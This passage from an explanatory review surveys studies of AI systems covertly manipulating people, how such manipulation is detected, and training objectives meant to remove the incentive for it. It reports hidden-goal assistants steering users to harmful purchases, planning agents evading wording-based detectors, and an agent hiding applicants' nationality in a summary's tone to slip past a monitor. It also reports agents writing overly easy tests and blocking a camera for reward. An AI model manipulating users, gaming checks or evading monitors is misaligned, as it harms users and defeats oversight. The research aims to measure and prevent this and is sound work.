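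The neutral assistant had instructions to serve the user. A second assistant had hidden instructions to promote one of the harmful options. According to its prompt, it would earn 100 points for succeeding, 50 for steering the user to another harmful option, and none for the best one. The third had the same instructions and a list of psychological strategies, such as charm, guilt and urgency.

| Share of cases | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
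|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful switches in purchases: 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the assistant given only a hidden goal. The hidden goal therefore added either 33 or 27 percentage points, a large effect either way.

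The list of strategies didn't increase harmful switches. With the list, ratings changed more for purchases and less for personal problems. With about 40 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest increase in harmful switches. But GPT-4o's training text presumably included all these tactics, so a hidden goal may be enough to make it use them.

The strategies may also have made the assistant's hidden motive easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of participants who talked to the assistant with strategies mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the assistant with only a hidden goal and none for the neutral one. Most participants in each group still found their assistant helpful.

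This trial comes close to measuring harm by the person's own standards, because each scenario states what the person needs and can afford. But that person was fictional, and participants may be less careful with an imaginary budget than with their own money.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger experiments at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They covered public policy, personal finance and health supplements. Each participant first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100, which in the finance studies meant dividing an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one.

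About a third of the participants then read cards that argued for one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. For one group, the model had a hidden goal of promoting one side and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent facts. For the other, it had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Afterwards, everyone gave their view again and could commit a small sum of money, such as a $1 bonus they could invest.

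The table shows the researchers' counts as percentages. "Changed sides" covers people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model. "Moved further" covers everyone else, and counts those who moved at least half the remaining distance towards the promoted extreme.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: moved further | 17% | 42% | 49% |
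| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: moved further | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: moved further | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The differences in donations and in payments for supplements were small enough to be due to chance. In finance, the conversations had a large effect on people's views and a smaller effect on how they used their bonus.

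The gap between the cards and the conversations doesn't measure manipulation, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The cards were one-sided too, and a conversation lets people ask questions, which may be why conversations worked so well for a technical subject like investing. The cards also differed between topics. In the health studies they were reviews from supposed users, which changed more minds than the analysts' views on the finance cards.

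Comparing the two groups that talked to the model is more informative, because only the model's instructions differed. In finance and policy, telling the model to manipulate people made a significant difference to only one of eight outcomes, the share of finance participants who moved further. In health, it affected both measures of belief. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, especially when it had only a hidden goal. The researchers suspect that the model's safety training made it stick closely to its script.

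Results also differed between India, the UK and the US on every outcome. These comparisons pool people who talked to the model with people who only read cards, so they show that participants in the three countries differ in how readily they change their minds or spend a bonus, but don't test whether manipulation works better in one country than another.

The studies don't measure harm, because the researchers chose at random which fund to promote and neither was the wrong choice. King (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says the results, which come from a controlled setting, don't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company has nevertheless added an exploratory threshold to its safety framework, covering models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm.

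### Counting manipulative tactics

An agent's wording is easier to measure than its effect on people, because an assessor can run a detector over any set of transcripts. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model as a judge to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. They found at least one tactic in 8.8% of replies when the tested model had only a hidden goal and in 30.3% when it had instructions to manipulate, but the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%.

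Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an outside group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These correlations don't show that appeals to fear backfire, because the model may use them when someone is already resisting.

The judge is also unreliable on difficult cases. It classified 94.8% of clear examples correctly, but its accuracy against human labels was only 57.3% on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On a small sample, experts' agreement with the judge was weak (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and their agreement with the lay labellers was no better than chance (−0.05). If people can't agree on which replies are manipulative, a rate of 8.8% doesn't mean much by itself. It is more useful for comparing two versions of a model with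 the same judge.

### Tests without people

Benchmarks also replace the human participant with a model. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models in 1,000 scenarios where a user wants advice, for example on a purchase, a career choice or an emotional problem. GPT-4o plays the user in a four-turn conversation, using a written profile that includes psychological weaknesses. GPT-4o then reads the transcript, including the tested model's private reasoning, and scores it from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies.

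Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 out of 150, significantly more than the other nine models. These four are among the most capable models tested. GPT-5.4 is about as capable but scored lower, so capability doesn't seem to determine the score. Two strategies, flatly denying facts and insisting on a falsehood when challenged, never appeared in 13,000 conversations. Flattery was among the most common strategies.

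Yue and colleagues also changed the models' instructions. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy, its scores for encouraging dependency and for emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points. When they gave it a goal such as prolonging the conversation, the two scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36. The simulated user's resistance to GPT-5.4 hardly changed under either kind of instruction. Such comparisons are a good use of a benchmark because the scenarios, the simulated user and the judge stay the same.

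The effects of manipulation on people are harder to learn from a benchmark. The judge also rated how well the simulated user resisted, and across 65 averages this rating fell as the manipulation score rose (correlation −0.89). But GPT-4o played the user and gave both ratings from the same transcript, so the correlation may mostly reflect how GPT-4o models the effects of manipulation. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may lack real users' irrationality and complex resistance.

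Akbulut and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro on simulated participants, and it used manipulative tactics more than twice as often as with real people in both conditions. With simulated participants, 64.5% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to manipulate, and 22.3% did when it had only a hidden goal. The researchers think the simulated participants behaved differently from real people. They could also use more aggressive instructions when no real person was involved, which might explain part of the gap.

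When an agent plans, its wording can be an even worse guide to whether it is manipulating people. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) told assistants to steer simulated users towards bad decisions, and let some of the assistants plan a strategy first. Those that planned got lower scores for manipulative wording, yet users complied with them more often. Assistants without a plan tended to contradict the user openly, while those with one might agree at first and then gradually emphasise the risks of what the user wanted to do.

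A yes-or-no detector missed 73% of the malicious assistants in this study, though it almost never flagged a benign one. When it instead gave a score from 0 to 10, and any score above a low threshold counted as manipulation, it missed 20%. Pi and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best on their own data, so the detector would probably miss more on other data.

### Whether knowing the person helps

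An agent with a better model of a person might manipulate that person more effectively. The results of the two best-known experiments on this question, both about political persuasion, seem to conflict.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people hold short online debates about American social and political issues, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers compared how far people moved towards their opponent's side.

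GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who had no data. Without the data, GPT-4 raised them by 22%, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents didn't benefit from the data. The article originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without ($P = 0.04$), and many people took this as proof that personalisation works.

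That result came from a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (September 2026) gives the correct value as $P = 0.07$. The odds were 49% higher with personal data, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the experiment is consistent with both no benefit and a very large one.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had enough participants to measure the benefit of personalisation precisely. They assigned 76,977 British adults to experiments with 19 language models and 707 political issues. Some models received a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. For others, the training data also included demographic and political details. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. A model told only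 to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.34 points, so personalisation added about a twentieth of that.

Other changes had much larger effects. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points. Strategies from psychology were less effective, and some, such as reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

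These two experiments are consistent, because a small benefit like the one in Britain lies well within Salvi and colleagues' interval. For political arguments, the larger experiment is much better evidence, and personal data seems to help only a little.

Besides storing facts about a person, a human model can also predict how that person will respond to a particular reply. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested this, under the name reward modelling. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change, so it was using a human model to plan one step ahead.

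Choosing replies this way added 2.32 points for two open Llama models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. The gain was only about 0.63 points for models that leading companies had already trained extensively, perhaps because their 12 candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter. Since personal data added so little, the forecasts probably worked mainly by identifying replies that persuade most people. The message-only baseline in Jiang and Wang's proposed negotiation experiment would also capture this general persuasiveness.

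The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An invented statistic gives people a false reason to change their minds, so it can be manipulative even if it sounds like evidence. Akbulut and colleagues' eight tactics don't include making up facts, so their detector could miss a model that persuades people this way.

Personalisation may matter more for other kinds of influence. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reported earlier experiments in which ChatGPT wrote effective messages tailored to people's psychological profiles, in marketing and health as well as politics. The experiments used written messages and measured attitudes and intentions. The trial by Sabour and colleagues is closer to covert manipulation, but all three of its assistants received the participant's personality scores, so it didn't test whether the scores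 helped. In Dezfouli and colleagues' game, the agent needed a good prediction of each person's next choice to hide the rewards. Political arguments don't depend on timing in this way, so we can infer little from them about an agent that steers someone through hundreds of small choices.

### Planning what to say from what someone believes

Suppose one customer avoids a dishwasher because they think it is noisy, and another because they think it wastes water. To sell it truthfully, an assistant has to find out which concern the customer has and then mention the fact that answers it. Researchers call this planning theory of mind. The assistant has to decide what to ask and what to reveal, which requires more than answering questions about a character's beliefs.

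*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), by Moore and colleagues, tests this ability with a persuasion game called MindGames. People did better than OpenAI's o1-preview when the persuader had to discover the other side's preferences, but the model did better when it already knew them. The model was therefore weaker at finding out what the other side wanted than at working out what to say.

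*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* claims that models can persuade people without this ability, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results fit that claim. A model that gives 25 facts in a conversation is likely to mention one that matters to the listener, even if it never asks what matters to them.

The ability to model people's beliefs could still make an agent more dangerous. A persuader who uses the listener's beliefs can say only the one misleading sentence that will work, which would be hard to detect from the wording. Sabour and colleagues instructed their manipulative assistants to reason about the user's beliefs, desires and emotions before each reply. The trial had no manipulative assistant without those instructions, so its results don't show how much the instructions contributed.

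### Looking for steering in behaviour logs

Some influence involves no words. A game or a shopping app can steer people by deciding when to give a reward, as Dezfouli and colleagues' agent did. In a 2026 proposal, George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, describe how an auditor could look for this in records of what users chose and what they received:

1. Fit a very small recurrent network, with only four hidden units, to a user's choices and rewards, so that it predicts their next choice.
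2. Use the network to calculate where the user's preference would settle if they kept choosing one option and never got a reward. This is called a fixed point.
3. Compare the result with the range found among people whose rewards nobody had manipulated, and flag users who fall outside it.

The researchers tested the idea on two tasks, one where people chose between two options and one where they decided whether to press a key. In the first task, the fixed point moved from −0.24 under ordinary rewards to +1.11 when an agent was steering. If these are log-odds, the chance of choosing one of the options settles at 44% without steering and 75% with it. The agent had changed how people responded to a lack of reward, as well as their individual choices. Because the network is so small, an auditor can inspect this change directly.

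George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed point before any steering predicts how susceptible they will be, with a correlation of −0.60. If they define susceptibility as the change from that starting point, and steering pushes everyone towards the same preference, then people who start further away will change more almost by definition. An auditor could use such a prediction to protect the most susceptible users, but a company could also use it to target them.

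The method is far less ready for a real app than for a two-option game. People's preferences change for many innocent reasons, such as a new product or a change in income, and a shop's discounts are meant to affect what people buy. Even a fairly accurate test would produce many false alarms if steering is rare. Suppose an app steers 1,000 of its million users, and the test flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 49,950 people wrongly and only 900 correctly. An auditor would do better to compare whole groups of users, ideally against a group whose rewards the app assigned at random.

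### What the EU ban requires

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. Under Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, someone who wants to show that a system falls under the main ban on manipulation has to establish roughly four things:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
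- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate provision bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. It has a similar threshold for harm.

Because of the wording "aim or effect", an assessor doesn't have to prove that the agent planned to distort anyone's behaviour. Transcripts and system prompts can provide evidence of the techniques, though people disagree about what counts as manipulative.

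Showing that someone would have decided differently is harder. In Sabour and colleagues' purchase scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 61 of 100 cases with the hidden-goal assistant and 28 of 100 with the neutral one. So at least 33 of those 61 switches, or 54%, would not have happened with the neutral assistant. The figures in the abstract give a minimum of 43%. A controlled trial can show that many people changed their decisions because of the assistant, but it can't identify which ones.

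Experiments are unlikely to demonstrate significant harm, because causing it would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured smaller effects, partly for this reason and partly because small harms to individuals can add up across a society. Talking one customer into spending £200 too much on a dishwasher probably isn't significant harm under the Act. If a shop does this to a million customers, it costs them £200 million in total, and a court would have to decide whether a loss spread across so many people counts as significant harm to a group.

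## Designing objectives that do not reward manipulation

A designer can try to remove an agent's reason to manipulate people instead of catching the manipulation afterwards. The cooking robot described earlier had such a reason because, over three sessions, it could earn 18 approval points by teaching its owner to cook but 20 by talking the owner out of learning and serving ready meals. Its forecasts were correct, and it needs such forecasts to teach well. The designs below therefore keep the human model and change the rewards the agent gets for using it.

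### Comparing people with how they would have been

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise a recommender for the way it changes its users' preferences. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network on records of what a recommender showed and what users picked. The network estimates a user's current preferences, and an assumed rule for how people choose turns the estimate into a predicted pick.
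2. Use this human model to simulate a user under a new recommender, adding each simulated pick to the user's history.
3. Simulate the same user under a recommender that shows items at random. This is the baseline.
4. Score every item that the user picks under the new recommender three times: by the user's preferences at that moment, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had under the baseline. Train the recommender to maximise the sum.

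A change in taste costs nothing under this objective if the user would have enjoyed the same items anyway.

Suppose the cooking robot's score is the owner's approval at the time plus approval judged by the owner's original wishes. Over three sessions, teaching earns $18 + 18 = 36$ points and changing the owner's mind earns $20 + 4 = 24$, so the robot teaches. If the original wishes count half as much, changing the owner's mind scores higher over fourteen or more sessions. If their weight is 0.6 or more, teaching always scores higher, however far ahead the robot plans.

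The choice of baseline is harder. Initial preferences are simple to use, but this baseline penalises the agent for changes that people make for their own reasons. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could see all the available content and choose freely how to develop. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers use random recommendations instead. Random recommendations also influence people. If four-fifths of the videos on a platform support one political party, about four-fifths of a random selection will too, and the penalty will then favour drifting towards that party. For other agents, such as a cooking robot, it is also unclear what would count as random behaviour.

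Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so the recommender had an incentive to manipulate preferences. The table gives total scores over ten recommendations.

| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By the random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks many steps ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
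| Looks many steps ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company would notice. These recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves, but a real company would have to train on a learned human model. When the researchers trained recommenders on such a model, the three scores summed to 15.5 with the penalty and 3.4 without it. The human model's estimate for the recommender without the penalty was 7.2, more than double the true figure. Its estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but a designer who relied on them would have underestimated the harm.

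A penalty of this kind also discourages good influence, such as introducing someone to music they would never have found. Carroll and colleagues accept this and present a departure from the baseline as a reason to investigate. They also point out that an ordinary objective involves a value judgement too, since it does not penalize changing people at all.

### Giving no credit for changing the person

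Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, don't penalise change. They stop the agent from earning anything through it. The designers first mark part of the state as delicate, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Call this part $z$, and suppose it holds the owner's wishes. The agent then evaluates each action $a$ as follows:

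1. Predict how $z$ would develop under some default action, $\bar{a}$. This gives $z_{\bar{a}}$.
2. Predict what $a$ would do to everything else, while $z$ follows $z_{\bar{a}}$.
3. Add up the rewards in this partly fictional future, and choose the action with the highest total.

An ordinary agent maximises $U(a, z_a)$, where $z_a$ is how the wishes would actually develop after $a$. This agent maximises $U(a, z_{\bar{a}})$, so it gains nothing from the difference between $z_a$ and $z_{\bar{a}}$.

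In the paper's example, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay where they are even if pushed, so pushing adds nothing to its expected score and it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

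The cooking robot behaves similarly. It holds the owner's wishes fixed at their present value, which makes teaching worth 18 points and the alternative 4, so it teaches. If the owner gives up cooking because of a new job, the robot bases its next calculation on the new wishes and serves ready meals. A penalty based on the original wishes would still give the robot an incentive to offer lessons.

Designers must choose carefully what to mark as delicate. Lessons work by changing what the owner knows, so if knowledge is marked as delicate, the robot gets no credit for anything the owner learns. If beliefs are marked as delicate, the kitchen robot gains nothing from saying truthfully where the mug is. The objective also depends on a situation that never occurs, in which the robot acts but the owner's wishes develop as if it hadn't. Experiments alone can't measure this for plans of more than one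 step, so the designers need a simulator, in this case a model of the human.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated recommender whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in their preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and under 15% more training time. It didn't stop the drift, because accurate recommendations also change these users' preferences, and even random ones changed them slightly.

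The method removes the incentive to change people, but an agent can still change them as a side effect. The researchers argue that this is acceptable when the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended influence rarely does harm. They suggest that political beliefs may qualify, since people already face pressure from many directions, but they admit that stability is hard to prove. When stability is in doubt, a penalty on change is the better choice because it also penalises side effects.

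### Planning one step at a time

The plan to change the owner's mind gives up points in the first session to earn more later. An agent that learns only from immediate rewards has no incentive to do this, however much it knows about people. But learning this way also removes the incentive to teach a dull first lesson that makes later ones easier.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to avoid this cost by having an overseer look ahead on the agent's behalf. (MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.) Training goes like this:

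1. The agent takes an action and receives any immediate reward, $r_t$.
2. An overseer judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. This gives the approval, $r^A_t$.
3. Training adjusts the agent to increase $r_t + r^A_t$ for that action alone. Later rewards have no effect on it.

Suppose a cookery teacher oversees the robot, adding 5 points for a sound lesson and subtracting 5 for discouraging the owner. In the first session, the robot then earns $6 + 5 = 11$ points for teaching and $2 - 5 = -3$ for discouraging the owner, so it teaches. If the overseer instead added a forecast of the owner's later approval scores, teaching would earn $6 + 12 = 18$ points and discouraging the owner would earn $2 + 18 = 20$, so the robot would go back to discouraging the owner. MONA leaves the overseer to judge which influence is acceptable.

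Experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model summarised a loan application and then decided on it using only the summary. The applicant's nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary agent, unlike the MONA agent, learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. In another setting, agents wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were too easy. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden ones.

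The approval used to train an agent must not depend on real outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result to rate the agent's summary. The agent learned to sway the frozen model through the summary's tone. If a person made the decision, the same training would reward the agent for covertly influencing them.

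Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a less reliable overseer. In this small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the data released with MONA, agents used this trick in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and never after MONA training with perfect approval. Heath replaced the perfect approval with learned classifiers. The best agent trained this way also never used the trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, while the original agents had trained for about a million. Because it had barely learned the task, it had little chance to learn the trick, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

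MONA's main limitation is that many forms of manipulation need only one step. Flattery works at once, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to manipulate simulated users in training that covered only one or two exchanges. If the owner rates each session after the robot has changed their mind, the robot earns 8 points for changing it and 6 for teaching, all within one step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA has to be combined with other methods in such cases. Choosing an overseer whom the agent isn't talking to would help.

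An agent trained with MONA also doesn't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise, such as a strong move in Go that looks like a blunder. The researchers therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but argued that it would become useful once agents could find harmful strategies that people can't detect.

### Rating advice after seeing where it leads

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, address the kind of single-step manipulation that MONA leaves alone. When people rate advice straight after a conversation, they have to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can improve its rating by making them too optimistic. Liang and colleagues delay the rating:

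1. A simulated customer asks a shopping chatbot about three products and decides which to buy, if any.
2. A world model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television really has the 8K resolution that the customer needs.
3. A simulated evaluator sees the outcomes of two such conversations and picks the better one.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the preferred kind of advice.

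The world model doesn't use the chatbot's claims to predict the outcome, so a false claim about the resolution can't improve the rating. The chatbot can still influence which product the customer buys. If the world model overrates one product, training may teach the chatbot to recommend it.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who chose questions from a short menu and received answers that one of the chatbots had written in advance.

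| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were equally pleased with both chatbots at first, so a company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen no problem. The large difference in regret is good evidence that the method reduces deception about facts a buyer can check later.

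Hindsight doesn't protect people's wishes, however. By the end of the third session, the owner who has lost interest in cooking gives the whole experience 26 points, compared with 18 for the lessons. If the robot were trained on ratings like these, it would learn to change the owner's mind. Hindsight corrects a false belief about a television, but the person's wishes may have changed since they asked for help. This couldn't happen in Liang and colleagues' study, because each participant had a fixed requirement to meet. One remedy would be for an evaluator to judge the outcome by the requirements the person stated at the start.

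The MONA researchers object that ratings based on outcomes can teach an agent to plan several steps ahead, as in their loan experiment. They prefer to have overseers judge in advance, with tools that help them detect flattery and false claims. The two methods address different faults. Hindsight is the better fit for a shopping assistant that gives advice once, because misleading claims are the more likely problem there. MONA makes more sense for an agent that works with someone for months.

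### Separating prediction from action

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for Scientist AI, a powerful predictor with no goals of its own. Its world model generates theories about what causes what, weighted by how simple they are and how well they fit the data. An inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer to a question by averaging over those theories. Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards a prediction for what happens after people read it. The system also treats "someone wrote X" as a different statement from "X is true", so it can learn from people's claims without imitating them.

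A predictor with no goals can still influence people. Suppose telling the owner that they have a 90% chance of giving up cooking discourages them, which makes the chance 90%, while telling them 10% encourages them, which makes it 10%. Both predictions are accurate, so training for accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor gives. The 2025 paper proposes asking for the probability assuming nobody reads the answer. That question has a single answer, say 30%, though it may become inaccurate once the owner reads it. A second copy of the predictor can check whether releasing the answer would do harm.

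*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalises the argument and proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under two main assumptions. The first is that dangerous predictors are very rare among all possible predictors, because a dangerous one would have to understate the risk of harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The second is that training contains no signal that favours them. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse the predictor. The paper specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't supply an algorithm for it.

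The predictor can serve as a guardrail for an agent. It estimates the probability of harm if the agent acts and if it does nothing, and blocks the action when the log-odds differ by more than a threshold. Suppose the harm is that the owner comes to object to how the robot influenced them. The predictor puts this at 0.5 if the robot talks them out of cooking, 0.03 if it gives a lesson, and 0.02 if it does nothing. The differences are

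$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{change the wishes:} \quad & \ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} - \ln\frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 3.9 \\
\text{teach:} \quad & \ln\frac{0.03}{0.97} - \ln\frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.4
\end{aligned}
$$

With a threshold of 1, the guardrail allows only the lesson. Without the guardrail, an agent that maximised approval would use the same honest predictor to choose the other plan. The predictor's lack of goals doesn't protect people from the goals of the agent that consults it. The 2025 paper also warns that people could use Scientist AI to write propaganda. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

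The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. When a rule is vague, the 2025 version blocks any action that breaks it under at least one plausible reading. If one such reading counts all intentional influence as manipulation, the guardrail will block the cooking lesson too.

Yann LeCun proposes building the safeguard into the planner. A world model predicts the result of each plan, and the agent chooses the plan that best meets its objective while satisfying constraints its designers fixed in advance. One constraint might rule out any plan that lowers the owner's predicted interest in cooking by more than a tenth. The robot would then teach, no matter how many points it could earn by changing the owner's mind. A penalty is weaker than a constraint because a large enough reward can outweigh it. But the planner checks the constraint against a predicted owner, so it can still exploit errors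 in the human model. Using an ensemble of human models would catch some of these errors.

### Learning what the person wants

An assistance game treats the person's approval as evidence about what they want, not as the reward. The person and the assistant share one reward function, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the situation, both of their actions, and the person's goal, $\theta$. Only the person knows $\theta$, so the assistant has to infer it from the person's actions.

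If the robot knows that the owner wants to cook, changing the owner's mind earns 4 points over three sessions and teaching earns 18, because $\theta$ stays the same whatever the owner says later. If the robot is unsure, it has a reason to ask. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the owner wants to cook and a 0.3 chance that they would really prefer easy meals. If they prefer easy meals, a lesson is worth 2 points and a ready meal 9. On average, a lesson is worth $0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 2 = 4.8$ points and a ready meal $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 9 = 3.4$. If the robot asks first and gets a truthful answer, it can expect $0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 9 = 6.9$ points.

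*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied this to building houses in a simplified version of *Minecraft*. Only the person sees the blueprint. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, too many for the assistant to consider one by one, so a neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A tree search adapted from AlphaZero uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

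The assistant needed a model of a human to practise with. Models that only pursued the goal built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted well but built too slowly, finishing 41% of a house in ten minutes, while people finished 80%. The researchers used a model that combined imitation with search, which finished 75%.

Real participants rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When someone corrected it by removing one wrong block, it often removed similar ones. The researchers also tried rewarding a model-free assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building.

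For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one language model play a user with a written task and another judge the result against that task. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the user. It might still learn to fool the judge, as Qwen-AgentWorld did during its training. For programming, the researchers suggest hidden tests, which are harder to game.

The assumption that $\theta$ is fixed is a more basic problem. It removes the robot's incentive to change the owner's wishes, but it also leaves the robot unable to account for owners changing their own minds. If the designers let $\theta$ change and reward the robot by its latest value, the incentive to influence it returns. Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment measured helpfulness with a blueprint that never changed, so it couldn't show whether an assistant would try to make people want a house that was easier to build.
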